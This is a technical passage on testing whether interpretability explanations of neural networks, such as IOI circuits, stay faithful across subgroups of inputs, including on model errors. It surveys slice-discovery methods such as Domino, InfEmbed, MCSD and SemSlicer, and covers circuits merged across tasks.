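A_err = the share of wrongly answered prompts on which the circuit chooses the same wrong answer

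The gap is A_ok − A_err. When the model gets a prompt wrong and there are only two candidate names, as in IOI, the circuit can disagree with the model only by giving the correct answer. With more candidates, it can also disagree by giving a different wrong answer, so Zhang and colleagues also suggest reporting how often the circuit gives any wrong answer on the prompts the model gets wrong.

They tested the 26-head IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues had found by hand, and three circuits found by automated methods. ACDC removes connections one at a time if the output barely changes without them. EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate each connection's importance and keeps the most important ones. Edge Pruning uses optimisation to learn which connections to keep. The table also covers Docstring, the Python documentation task that Miller and colleagues used, in which the model chooses the next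 argument name from 14 candidates.

| Task and circuit | Ablation | Normalised faithfulness | A_ok | A_err | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, manual | Mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% | 84.3 |
| IOI, ACDC | Mean | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% | 85.5 |
| IOI, EAP-IG | Mean | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% | 57.4 |
| IOI, Edge Pruning | Mean | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% | 86.9 |
| IOI, manual | Resample | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% | 50.5 |
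| Docstring, manual | Mean | 1.017 | 77.1% | 35.8% | 41.3 |
| Docstring, manual | Resample | 0.765 | 47.2% | 38.9% | 8.2 |
| Docstring, EAP-IG | Resample | 0.842 | 66.3% | 66.3% | 0.0 |

Under mean ablation, every IOI circuit reproduces at least 97.3% of the model's correct choices and at most 41.7% of its errors. All three automated methods searched for a circuit that matched the model's whole output distribution, including on prompts the model gets wrong. EAP-IG reproduces the most errors, but its circuit has 6,498 connections, compared with 402 for ACDC, so some of its advantage may come from keeping more of the model.

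The overall score barely registers this failure. GPT-2 small made 884 errors on 100,000 prompts, so the manual circuit's overall agreement with the model is

0.99116 × 99.5% + 0.00884 × 15.2% ≈ 98.75%

The circuit's overall agreement would be 99.5% if it reproduced every error and 98.6% if it reproduced none, a difference of 0.9 percentage points.

An answer key that always outputs the correct name, with no analysis of the model, agrees with GPT-2 small on every prompt except the model's 884 errors. This is 99.1% agreement, which is higher than the manual circuit's. Overall agreement is therefore not enough to distinguish an explanation of the model from a list of right answers. Splitting the prompts by whether the model answered correctly reveals the difference, because the answer key has an A_ok of 100% and an A_err of 0%, while a perfect explanation would have 100% on both. The manual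 circuit's 99.5% and 15.2% are much closer to the answer key's scores. The three-step algorithm that Wang and colleagues used to describe the circuit is also closer to the answer key, since it always outputs the name that appears once and could never make the model's mistakes.

The gap doesn't appear everywhere. On Docstring under resample ablation, the EAP-IG circuit reproduces 66.3% of the model's correct choices and 66.3% of its errors. This is far better than guessing among 14 names, and it shows that a circuit can capture errors as well as successes. But the circuit still gives a different answer from the model on about a third of prompts. The manual Docstring circuit shows more clearly why the gap shouldn't be reported alone. Changing from mean to resample ablation reduces its gap from 41.3 to 8.2 points, but almost entirely because the circuit reproduces fewer of the model's successes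 (A_ok falls from 77.1% to 47.2%), with hardly any improvement on errors.

Circuits may miss errors on IOI partly because only about 1% of the prompts used to search for a circuit produced errors. That can't be the whole reason, because a gap also appeared on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, where Google's Gemma 2 2B got 38% of the search examples wrong. A circuit with 1% of that model's connections reproduced 80.3% of its correct choices and 54.4% of its errors. Circuits can reproduce most of the missing errors on IOI, as Zhang and colleagues showed by restoring parts that the manual circuit leaves out.

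The split needs enough errors to be informative. Zhang and colleagues left out two tasks on which the models made only seven and five errors, because estimates from so few prompts would have been too noisy. Errors were also rare on IOI, so they ran the full model on 100,000 prompts and collected 884 errors. To save compute, they scored the circuits on only those 884 prompts and a sample of 10,000 that the model answered correctly, then weighted the results to match the original proportions.

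Correctness is usually unknown when a model is in use, which limits its value as a label. A low A_err shows that the explanation fails on the model's mistakes, but users still cannot tell which new inputs belong to that group. The group may also combine several kinds of mistake with different causes.

### Are the missing errors just close calls?

These results can be read in a less damaging way. A model's errors may tend to be close decisions, in which its first choice only just beats the second. If a circuit were the model plus a little random noise, it would reverse some close decisions and leave the clear ones unchanged, so it would agree with the model less often on errors because they are close.

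The matched comparison mentioned earlier tests this. Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct answer whose margin (the model's lead for its first choice) was within 0.1 logits of the error's. If random noise were the whole explanation, agreement should be about equal within these pairs. The gaps changed as follows:

| Task and circuit | Ablation | Gap on all prompts | Gap on pairs with equal margins |
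|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, manual | Mean | 84.3 | 80.1 |
| IOI, EAP-IG | Mean | 57.4 | 39.5 |
| IOI, EAP-IG | Resample | 46.4 | 21.6 |
| Docstring, manual | Mean | 41.3 | 37.1 |
| Docstring, EAP-IG | Resample | 0.0 | −9.0 |

For the manual IOI circuit, close calls account for about 4 points of the 84-point gap. On equally close decisions, the circuit still reproduces 94.9% of the model's correct choices and 14.8% of its errors. Random noise would not be so one-sided, so the circuit must be leaving out something that pushes the model towards the wrong name. For EAP-IG under resample ablation, however, comparing equally close decisions removes more than half of the gap.

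The multiple-choice results were just as mixed. Matching eliminated the gap for the Llama 3.1 circuit on ARC-Challenge, but on an easier set of science questions, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained for Gemma 2 2B circuits containing 5%, 10% or 20% of the model's connections. Matching also covers only errors that have a suitable partner. On IOI, 805 of the 884 errors had one, but on a subtraction task only 20 of 56 did.

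Matching on margin is useful with other labels too. If a circuit does worse on questions about law than on questions about sport, a researcher can check whether the model's margins are smaller on the law questions. If the gap in the circuit's performance disappears when comparing questions with similar margins, the circuit may have no special problem with law, although it still can't be relied on to reproduce the model's answers about law.

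### Which labels to try first

Where an answer key exists, a good first choice is to split the inputs by whether the model answered correctly, because this requires no extra labeling and has exposed some of the largest gaps so far. For generated prompts, the next labels to try are the template and the order of the names, since the program that wrote the prompts can record both. On IOI, these two labels have separated groups with different scores and even different circuits.

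Length is nearly as easy to record and often tracks difficulty. *Failure by Interference* (2025) examines how language models close parentheses, with a separate circuit for prompts that need one, two, three or four closing parentheses. Each circuit contains all of the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, plus the most important attention heads, counting a head once for each token position it acts at. In GPT-2 small, one such head was enough for a faithfulness of 0.96 on prompts with one parenthesis and 0.91 on those with two. On prompts with three, reaching 0.90 took 1,264 heads. If most of a test set consisted of short prompts, a circuit with a single head could score well on average while leaving out nearly all the heads needed for the long ones. Circuit size does not always increase with length. CodeLlama 7B, a model trained on program code, needed 31 heads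 for one parenthesis, 23 for two, 5 for three and 152 for four.

Language matters because developers often check explanations in English even when users write in another language. In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) asked two models to answer questions in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali, quote the words in the question that supported each answer, and add an explanation in either the same language or English. They then hid the quoted words and recorded how often the answer changed, since hiding words the model relied on should often change its answer.

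On a Hindi version of a test of logical inference, hiding the quoted words changed 71.9% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers when it explained itself in Hindi, but only 46.1% when it explained itself in English. Its accuracy was almost the same in both cases, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the problem. Banerjee and colleagues machine-translated the questions, but this can't explain the drop, because both conditions used the same Hindi text. Testing English questions with English explanations would not have revealed it either, since the figure there was 65.7%. Identifying the weak group, Hindi questions with English explanations, requires labels for both the language of the question and the language of the explanation.

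Topic and source are worth checking whenever a test set pools several collections, as the result for Gemma 3 12B on moral dilemmas shows. Source is usually easier to obtain, because the file often has a column naming the original dataset.

Combining labels quickly produces small groups. IOI has 15 templates in two name orders, which makes 30 groups, or 60 when each is also split by whether the model answered correctly. On 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 small would make about 88 errors, or roughly three for each template and order. Some groups this small will score badly by chance, so it makes sense to start with single labels and combine only those that show a gap.

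User group is the obvious label to split by when explanations concern decisions about people. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) studied language models that turn SHAP values into a written explanation for someone who has been refused credit, a promotion or a place at law school. In data on Saudi employees, GPT-4o mini correctly stated whether the most important feature had counted for or against the person in 37% of women's cases and 70% of men's. A natural interpretation is that the model makes more mistakes because the person is a woman.

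The cause was work experience. Having one to five years of experience always counted in an employee's favour in these cases, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 explanations, apparently because it treated only longer experience as a good sign. Of the women, 53% had one to five years of experience, compared with 26% of the men. The same feature produced a gap between age groups, with 34% correct for younger employees and 67% for older ones. When Van den Bulck and colleagues told the model that the younger employees were older and changed nothing else, the figure only changed from 34% to 32%. The two most faithful models in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, showed no significant differences in faithfulness between groups.

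Sex and age were therefore only proxies for the group that mattered, employees of either sex with one to five years of experience. Grouping by sex made the failure look less severe because it mixed these employees with others whose explanations were mostly right. Van den Bulck and colleagues could trace the problem because their data recorded experience. Without it, the difference between women and men would have been the only visible sign of an error that affected nearly everyone in the one-to-five-year group.

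## Finding subgroups that nobody has labelled

When no column in the data records the property that matters, a researcher can have a program search for the group. This is slice discovery, and the full procedure has five steps:

1. Embed the inputs. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that similar inputs get similar numbers.
2. Attach the model's error on each input.
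3. Cluster the inputs into groups that are coherent, meaning that their members share something a person would recognise, and that have a high error.
4. Describe each group in words.
5. Confirm the description on inputs that the search did not use.

Researchers often leave out the last step. But a search for high-error groups will always return some, and among thousands of possible groups, some will look bad by chance.

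### How Domino works

Ordinary clustering groups similar inputs whether or not the model gets them wrong. In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) introduce a clustering method, also called Domino, that accounts for the model's errors separately from each input's embedding. They found that adding an input's loss (a number that grows with the model's error) to its embedding and then clustering as usual often fails, probably because the other numbers in the embedding outweigh the loss.

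Domino first embeds images with CLIP, a pair of networks that learned from 400 million captioned images to place pictures and text in the same space. It then assumes that every image belongs to one of 25 groups. Each group has a typical embedding with some spread around it, a mix of true labels and a mix of predictions by the classifier. The program looks for the groups that make the data most likely, by maximising

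ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · P(yᵢ | j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

Here P(j) is the prevalence of group j, zᵢ is the embedding of image i, yᵢ is its true label and ŷᵢ is the classifier's prediction. The exponent γ sets how much labels and predictions count compared with similarity.

Suppose two groups are equally large. An image's embedding is 100 times as likely under group A, but its combination of label and prediction is twice as likely under group B. With γ = 1, the image fits A better by 50 to 1. With γ = 10, the factor of 2 becomes 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the image fits B better by about 10 to 1. Eyuboglu and colleagues used γ = 10. They advise lowering γ when the groups look incoherent and raising it when the classifier does well on the groups.

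Many of the 25 groups contain mostly correct predictions, so Domino ranks them by how far the mix of predictions differs from the mix of labels. If 90% of a group's images show birds but the classifier finds birds in only 40%, the group ranks high. But a group can rank last even if the classifier gets every image in it wrong. This happens when half of the images show birds, because the two mixes are then identical. Domino makes such groups less likely by starting each group from a single combination of label and prediction, such as birds that the classifier missed.

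To describe a group of inputs, Domino averages their embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class. The difference represents what sets the group apart from its class, such as darkness in a group of cars photographed at night. Domino then compares this difference with the embeddings of thousands of phrases and returns the phrase whose embedding is closest.

### How often Domino finds a planted group

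To measure this, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases, each with a known group of inputs on which a trained classifier did badly. They used photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, and created the failures by making a subclass rare in the training data, giving it wrong labels, or making the right answer coincide with something irrelevant, as chest drains coincide with collapsed lungs. They kept a case only if accuracy on the known group was at least 10 percentage points lower than on the other inputs.

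Domino identified the planted group in 36% of cases, 12 points more than earlier methods. Its top-ranked description was the group's exact name in 35% of cases. Some of the misses may not be real failures, because a trained classifier can also do poorly on groups that weren't planted, and the benchmark doesn't count finding those. Even so, Domino missed nearly two thirds of the planted groups, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that no such group exists. Rare groups were generally the hardest to find.

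On photographs, Domino recovered planted groups more accurately with embeddings from CLIP or another large image network than with the classifier's own activations. The gap was nearly 15 points in the share of a discovered group's top ten members that belonged to the planted group. It was much smaller when the classifier relied on an irrelevant cue, probably because the classifier's activations then encode the cue. For these cue-based failures on photographs, Domino did worse than a baseline that sorts images by true label and prediction without any embedding, which is another reason to split by correctness before clustering.

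### Other definitions of a coherent group

Domino treats a group as coherent if its members look alike to CLIP. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, wanted groups whose members are "wrong for the same reason", and looked for the reason in the training data. They used influence functions, which estimate how much the loss on a test example would change if the model were trained again without a particular training example. The influence of training example z′ on test example z is

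I(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. Two test examples belong together if the same training examples help or harm them. Listing the influence of every training example would make the embedding as long as the training set, so their method, InfEmbed, compresses it to about 100 numbers and then applies k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

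When applied to a classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, InfEmbed grouped misclassified vine snakes and analogue clocks together. The training examples that most harmed predictions for this group all showed clock hands, which look a little like thin snakes. An embedding based on what the pictures mean would be unlikely to group them. A person still has to work out which feature of the harmful examples matters, and the method can only find kinds of error that already occur in the test data.

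Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, define coherence by neighbours. They link each input to its k nearest neighbours in the embedding, setting qᵢⱼ to 1 if input j is among the nearest neighbours of input i and to 0 otherwise. The compactness of a group is the number of links inside it divided by its size. Their method, MCSD, gives each input a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and solves

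maximise Σᵢ wᵢlᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ, subject to Σᵢ wᵢ ≤ αn

where lᵢ is the loss on input i, n is the number of inputs and α is the largest share of them that the group may contain. The first sum rewards high loss, the second rewards links between members, and λ sets the balance. The inputs with the largest weights form the group. To find another, the researcher removes them and runs the program again.

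A classifier recognised blond hair in 76.4% of the blond people in a set of celebrity photographs, but in only 33.8% of those in a group found by MCSD. The sampled members of that group were all men. In a set of toxic comments, the classifier caught 61.2% overall but only 25.2% of those in a group MCSD found. In the worst group Domino found, it caught 56.1%.

Both newer methods beat Domino on photographs from its own benchmark. The figures give the share of a group's top ten members that belonged to the planted group:

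| Cause of the planted failure | Domino, in the InfEmbed study | InfEmbed | Domino, in the MCSD study | MCSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare subclass | 40% | 65% | 52.5% | 61.1% |
| Irrelevant cue | 45% | 55% | 36.2% | 47.4% |
| Wrong labels | 60% | 67% | 51.7% | 60.6% |

Domino's scores differ by up to 12 points between the two studies, so we can't tell from the table whether InfEmbed or MCSD is better. On a second benchmark, InfEmbed found 91% of planted weaknesses, against 85% for PlaneSpot, but its false discovery rate was 15%, about twice PlaneSpot's. Yu and colleagues also report that MCSD finds the most compact groups, which is less impressive because it is designed to maximise compactness.

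All of these methods require the user to choose some settings, such as the number of groups or their size. *CB-SLICE* (2026) notes that researchers often choose the number of groups by rule of thumb, and examines whether the point where its own loss levels off is a better guide. It uses a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first predicts named concepts and then uses them to reach its answer. This ties each group to concepts the model has learned, but someone has to supply the concepts and train the extra model.

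### Pointing the search at an explanation

A probe is itself a classifier, so these methods apply to it without any change. A circuit needs one substitution. MCSD accepts any non-negative score for each input, so a researcher can replace the loss lᵢ with uᵢ, the circuit's unfaithfulness on input i:

maximise Σᵢ wᵢuᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ, subject to Σᵢ wᵢ ≤ αn and 0 ≤ wᵢ ≤ 1

The search then looks for similar inputs on which the circuit's output differs from the model's, whether or not the model is right. This substitution is an illustration, and the numbers in the example below are invented.

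Suppose we have 12 IOI prompts, and uᵢ is the absolute gap between the circuit's logit difference and the model's on prompt i. Suppose also that the embedding places the prompts in four clumps of three, so with k = 2 each prompt's nearest neighbours are the other two in its clump. In one clump, the names are also ordinary words, such as Rose, Mark and Grace, but the test data doesn't label this.

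| Clump | Unfaithfulness of its three prompts |
|---|---|
| Set in a shop | 0.2, 0.3, 2.5 |
| Set in a park | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 |
| Set in an office | 0.2, 0.3, 2.4 |
| Names that are also words | 1.5, 1.6, 1.7 |

The average gap is 0.94. Each pair of neighbours counts as two links, one in each direction. If the group may contain three prompts (α = 0.25) and λ is 0.5, the main candidates compare as follows.

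| Candidate group | Total unfaithfulness | Links inside the group | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three worst prompts (2.5, 2.4, 1.7) | 6.6 | 0 | 6.6 |
| The worst prompt and two with word-names (2.5, 1.7, 1.6) | 5.8 | 2 | 6.8 |
| All three with word-names | 4.8 | 6 | 7.8 |
| All three set in a shop | 3.0 | 6 | 6.0 |

Sorting by unfaithfulness alone would return the three worst prompts, which have nothing obvious in common. The altered objective instead selects the prompts whose names are also words, on which the circuit is always quite unfaithful, though never the most unfaithful. A researcher who read these prompts could hypothesize that the circuit fails on such names, write 200 new prompts containing them, and score each one.

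With λ below 0.3, the three worst prompts would have ranked above the word-names. In real data some clumps are much denser than others, so a very large λ would return the densest clump even if the circuit worked well there. The right λ also depends on the unit of the score, so it has to change when KL divergence replaces logit gaps. The share of logit difference recovered is a bad choice for uᵢ, because a single prompt with a tiny denominator could outweigh all the others. Capping the scores would also limit the effect of a few extreme prompts.

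Domino needs a different substitution, with the full model's answer in place of the true label and the circuit's answer in place of the prediction. On IOI, both answers can be coded as "the repeated name" or "the other name". Domino would then start some of its groups from prompts where the model wrongly repeats a name and the circuit does not. The 26-head circuit mostly fails to reproduce these errors, and the clusters might show whether they are one kind of mistake or several.

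To use InfEmbed, the researcher would have to replace the gradient of the test loss with the gradient of the unfaithfulness score. Each group would then contain prompts on which the same training examples make the circuit less faithful to the model. This would take a lot of compute for a large language model, since the method has to approximate H for the parameters it covers.

A score for a single prompt is also noisier than a classifier's loss, because a circuit can match the model on one input by coincidence. Wu and colleagues suggest a pessimistic score for single inputs, under which adding connections to a circuit can never make it look less faithful. If a circuit misdescribes the model on a whole group but happens to match its output on a third of the prompts, a search for groups may leave that third out, making the group look smaller and worse than it is.

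### Descriptions that fail on the complete group

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people draw correct conclusions from discovered groups. They trained an image classifier to detect airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli in everyday photographs. Domino and PlaneSpot each produced four groups for each of these five objects. As a baseline, the researchers added four random samples for each object, drawn from photographs in which the classifier had missed it, which made 60 groups in all.

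Fifteen computer science students with some experience of machine learning each saw 12 groups, 20 images at a time, without knowing where the groups came from. For each group, they described in words the kind of image they thought the classifier did badly on. Each group went to three students, which gave 180 hypotheses in total. The researchers then collected up to 40 photographs that fitted each description, whether or not the algorithm had picked them, and measured the classifier's accuracy on them. They counted a hypothesis as correct if this accuracy was more than 20 points below the classifier's overall accuracy for that kind of object.

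They could find enough matching photographs to test 136 of the hypotheses. Of these, 51% were correct:

| Source of the group | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. So Domino helped, but more than a quarter of the conclusions people drew from its groups were wrong. All three students gave the same description for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, and three different descriptions for 30%.

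How well a description fitted the 20 images had almost no correlation with whether it was correct (0.06). When at least 15 of the images matched the description, 60% of hypotheses were correct, about the same as the 61% for all groups from the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues suspect that because the algorithms look for inputs with high error, they may pick out the failures within a group and leave out its successes.

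The same could easily happen with circuits. Suppose a circuit's output differs from its model's on 10% of prompts of every kind, and 200 of the prompts mention a restaurant. The search could return the 20 restaurant prompts on which the outputs differ. This would look like a subgroup on which the circuit always fails, but the circuit would be no worse on restaurant prompts than on any others. We could only discover this by checking the other 180 restaurant prompts, which the search left out.

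The study covered one classifier and a set of photographs that anyone can describe. Groups of prompts might be harder to describe, because any two sentences share many properties and a reader cannot take in 20 sentences at a glance. Several of the students asked to see more than the 20 examples they were given. Most existing tools retrieve more examples that support a user's hypothesis, so Johnson and colleagues propose tools that look for counterexamples.

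### Groups that an embedding cannot separate

A search can find only groups whose members lie close together in the embedding. Networks learn to ignore variation that is irrelevant to their task, such as noise from a particular scanner. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) argue in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* that clustering cannot find failures caused by such variation, because the embedding has discarded it.

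They therefore clustered chest X-rays by their frequency content instead of a learned embedding. A Fourier transform splits an image into coarse patterns (low frequencies) and fine detail (high frequencies). They recorded each image's average strength at each frequency, then grouped images whose profiles had the same shape. This picks up differences in sharpness, noise and processing that a description of the lungs would leave out.

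The classifier was trained on images from one hospital and tested on a collection from elsewhere. For detecting fluid around the lungs, its area under the ROC curve was between 0.824 and 0.863 for every group defined by age, sex or X-ray direction, but 0.645 for the worst group defined by frequency profile. Someone who checked only the recorded labels would have missed this gap.

This supports the idea that the recorded labels miss failures, but Halimi and colleagues did not cluster the same images by a learned embedding, so their explanation of why embeddings would fail is still untested. The 0.645 also matches the figure for their outlier category, into which they merged every cluster with fewer than 10 images. Its members have unusual profiles but need not resemble one another, so it isn't the kind of coherent group that slice discovery is supposed to find. The outliers did better than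 average in two of nine comparisons, and they did not stand out on new images from the hospital that supplied the training data.

Swapping the first two names in an IOI prompt does not change its meaning, so an embedding that captures meaning would probably place the two versions close together. A search based on meaning could easily miss the gap in the circuit's scores between the two name orders, even though the gap affects half the test set. The search is therefore worth repeating with other descriptions of the prompts, such as their length, punctuation and tokenization, or the components that contribute to the model's output on each one.

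### Starting from a named property

Once somebody has a hypothesis, they can correct for a misleading sample by collecting every input that fits the hypothesis. With text, people usually search for keywords, which misses many of these inputs. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, tried keyword search on reviews about a hotel's location. The word "location" appeared in only 6% of them, and a longer list of phrases, written after reading many of the reviews, still found only 65%.

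SemSlicer is a tool that uses language models to label inputs. The user names a property, such as "Muslim" for comments that concern Muslims. SemSlicer turns it into a yes-or-no question, and a strong model can answer it for a few examples. A smaller, cheaper model then answers the question for every input in the dataset, using these examples as a guide. Labelling 6,000 comments cost about $1.70, compared with an estimated $432 for human workers.

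Yang and colleagues compared SemSlicer's results with existing labels for 26 groups in four datasets. They measured agreement with the F1 score, which is high only if the tool finds most of the group and includes little else. The best version, in which a person edited the questions, averaged 75.9%. Rare groups were much harder. In a set of online comments where each group made up between 0.5% and 2.9% of the data, the average was 59.2%, and no version exceeded 33% for comments about men. Some of the apparent mistakes were errors in the existing labels. The researchers checked 40 comments that SemSlicer seemed to have included wrongly and judged that 24 did belong.

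Imperfect groups can still reveal a gap. Classifiers did significantly worse than average on 7 of the 26 groups, and the best fully automatic version of SemSlicer identified all 7, with one false alarm. If a share P of the collected inputs really belongs to the group, and the mistakes are otherwise random, then

measured gap between the group and the rest ≈ P × true gap

With a true gap of 0.60 in faithfulness and a P of one half, the measured gap is about 0.30, which is still visible in a large enough sample. The gap could disappear if the mistakes are not random, for example if the labelling model misses the same unusual phrasings that cause the circuit to fail. The language models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably label more accurately.

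The first description of a property may also be the wrong one. A researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts about gender and got many that merely contained words like "she". The researcher cared about power imbalance between people, and a second run with that phrase gave groups that mostly fitted. Similarly, someone studying a circuit might ask for prompts that mention a restaurant, read them, and realise that the suspicious ones all contain a quotation.

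SemSlicer needs text that a language model can judge. CAPRA, which Li and colleagues propose for medical images without patient or equipment records, infers the missing labels from the image. For each attribute on a list, such as age, sex or image quality, a separate network estimates the probability of every possible value. These estimates can be overconfident, so CAPRA corrects them using a small set of images that do have records. For example, if the network assigns a 90% probability to poor quality but is right about such images only 70% of the time, the corrected probability will be closer to 70%.

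These probabilities can be used directly, with no need to assign each image to one group. If qᵢ is the corrected probability that input i belongs to a group and uᵢ is its unfaithfulness, the group's average is

Σᵢ qᵢuᵢ / Σᵢ qᵢ

so doubtful members count for less. The same formula would work for prompts with missing records, for example of the user's first language, if a small sample had them.

Li and colleagues compared the inferred groups with the real records for the attribute most closely tied to failures. On photographs of the retina, CAPRA's groups matched the records for 83.3% of images, compared with 37.6% for clusters of image embeddings. On chest X-rays, however, CAPRA's groups matched for 70.5%, slightly less than the embedding clusters and well below the 84.2% for a method that clusters heatmaps of the image regions the classifier relied on. They also used the inferred groups in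 five training methods meant to make classifiers more reliable on weak groups, and accuracy on the worst group improved in 14 of 15 comparisons. On the retinal photographs, having records for 2% to 5% of the images was enough to get most of the benefit.

CAPRA can infer only the attributes on its list, so it shares the main weakness of asking an expert to name the subgroups in advance. A list that works for one dataset can leave out the attribute that matters most in another. That attribute was the patient's age for photographs of the retina, but the lesion's position on the body for photographs of skin, where balanced accuracy differed by 50 points between positions.

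## Grouping inputs by the computation the model uses

The searches in the previous section mostly group inputs that resemble each other. But a model can process similar inputs in different ways, so researchers can also group inputs by the parts of the model that produce the answer. This can reveal that one circuit combines several separate computations, which a faithfulness score may miss even when researchers compute it separately for each group.

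### How averaging merges computations

Most automated methods estimate how much each connection matters on each example, average these estimates over all the examples, and keep the connections whose averages are furthest from zero. For a connection e and examples x₁ to xₙ, the average is

s(e) = (s(e, x₁) + … + s(e, xₙ)) / n

The procedure never checks whether the examples rely on the same connections. Suppose a dataset contains two kinds of prompt, A and B, which the model handles differently, and the circuit may keep three connections. These importances are invented:

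| Connection | Importance on A | Importance on B | Average if half the prompts are B | Average if 2% are B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used on both | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Used only on A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 9.8 |
| Used only on B | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0.16 |
| Opposite effects on A and B | 5 | −5 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Minor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If half the prompts are B, the circuit keeps the shared connection and one connection specific to each kind of prompt. It omits the connection with opposite effects on the two kinds, which matters on every prompt, because those effects cancel out in the average. The circuit would probably still score well on both kinds, so even scoring them separately would show no faithfulness gap. A researcher might then interpret the three connections as steps of a single algorithm that the model never runs.

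If only 2% of the prompts are B, the connection that B depends on ranks last, below even the minor one. The circuit would probably fail on B, but this would have little effect on the aggregate score.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, by Rai, Geva and Yao, demonstrates the merger on two real tasks. The first is simple addition, such as "10 + 50 =". The second is entity binding, which requires the model to track what is in each box. For example, a prompt may put the medicine in box D and the rose in box C, then ask what box D contains. The correct answer is "medicine". Rai and colleagues used EAP-IG to search for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and kept 5% of the model's connections. They scored the circuits on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches an empty circuit.

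| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on arithmetic | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit nearly fails on the other task, which suggests that the model uses different mechanisms for the two. Yet the mixed circuit does as well as the arithmetic circuit on arithmetic and better than the entity-binding circuit on entity binding. It is mostly the two single-task circuits combined. Of its connections, 28% appear in both, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. The model has roughly a million connections, so a 5% circuit has about 50,000, which leaves plenty of room for both.

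With EAP-IG, the pattern held for all ten combinations of model and task pair that Rai and colleagues tried, and no mixed circuit scored below 0.46 on either of its tasks. With EAP, a cruder gradient method, it held for seven of nine. In one of the exceptions, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on arithmetic but 0.08 on entity binding, which it had mostly left out. Scoring each task separately would have revealed that failure, but it would not have revealed any problem with the merged circuit in the table.

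The outcome also depends on how common each kind of prompt is. Rai and colleagues mixed IOI prompts with prompts in which GPT-2 small had to continue a repeated list of names. Once IOI made up 30% of the prompts, the circuit found on the mixture reached 88% of the faithfulness of a circuit found on IOI alone, and at 40% it matched that circuit. Hidden subgroups are often far rarer than that, and the experiment didn't test shares below 10%.

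### Several circuits within one task

Nobody would deliberately look for one circuit for addition and box contents. The more worrying possibility is that a single task also contains several mechanisms. To test this, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, which changed the difficulty, the sentence structure or the vocabulary but not the task itself. IOI prompts, for instance, had two or three people, active or passive verbs, and names or labels like "Person X". For each variant they found a circuit on 600 prompts, then ran a transfer test by scoring it on 200 prompts from another variant of the same task:

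shortfall from i to j = (score of j's own circuit on j) − (score of i's circuit on j)

The transfer fails if the shortfall is larger than the variation expected from choosing different test prompts. The tests covered 136 pairs across GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
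| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Of the 136 pairs, fewer than a third transfer in both directions, but this figure mostly reflects entity binding, which supplies 101 of the pairs. Sequence completion pairs always transfer, so changing the prompts doesn't always change the mechanism.

A one-way transfer can mean that one circuit contains what the other needs. In Llama, the circuit for two-person IOI prompts scores only 0.57 on three-person prompts, while the three-person circuit scores 0.98 on them. The three-person circuit also scores 0.98 on two-person prompts, higher than the two-person circuit's 0.90. Tracking three people may use everything needed to track two, plus something more.

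One of the largest drops comes from changing which box the question is about. In a list of eight boxes, Qwen's circuit for questions about the first box scores 0.80 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth, where a dedicated circuit scores 0.93. (The paper's main text gives the first-box circuit's score on its own prompts as 0.93, but the full results show 0.80.) The same circuit still scores 0.68 on the seventh box, so most of the drop occurs between the seventh and the eighth. Its average over all eight positions is 0.70, and the much lower score on the eighth box can't be seen from that average alone.

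The counts in the table depend on the definition of failure. Some failures are mild. For example, the circuit for the eighth box counts as failing to transfer to the fourth, but it scores 0.92 there, compared with 0.98 for the dedicated circuit. The test also detects only shortfalls, so a circuit with a larger effect than the model's always passes. Qwen's circuit for lists of eight boxes scores 1.98 on lists of two, nearly double the model's own effect, yet counts as a successful transfer. It should count as a failure if faithfulness means resembling the model.

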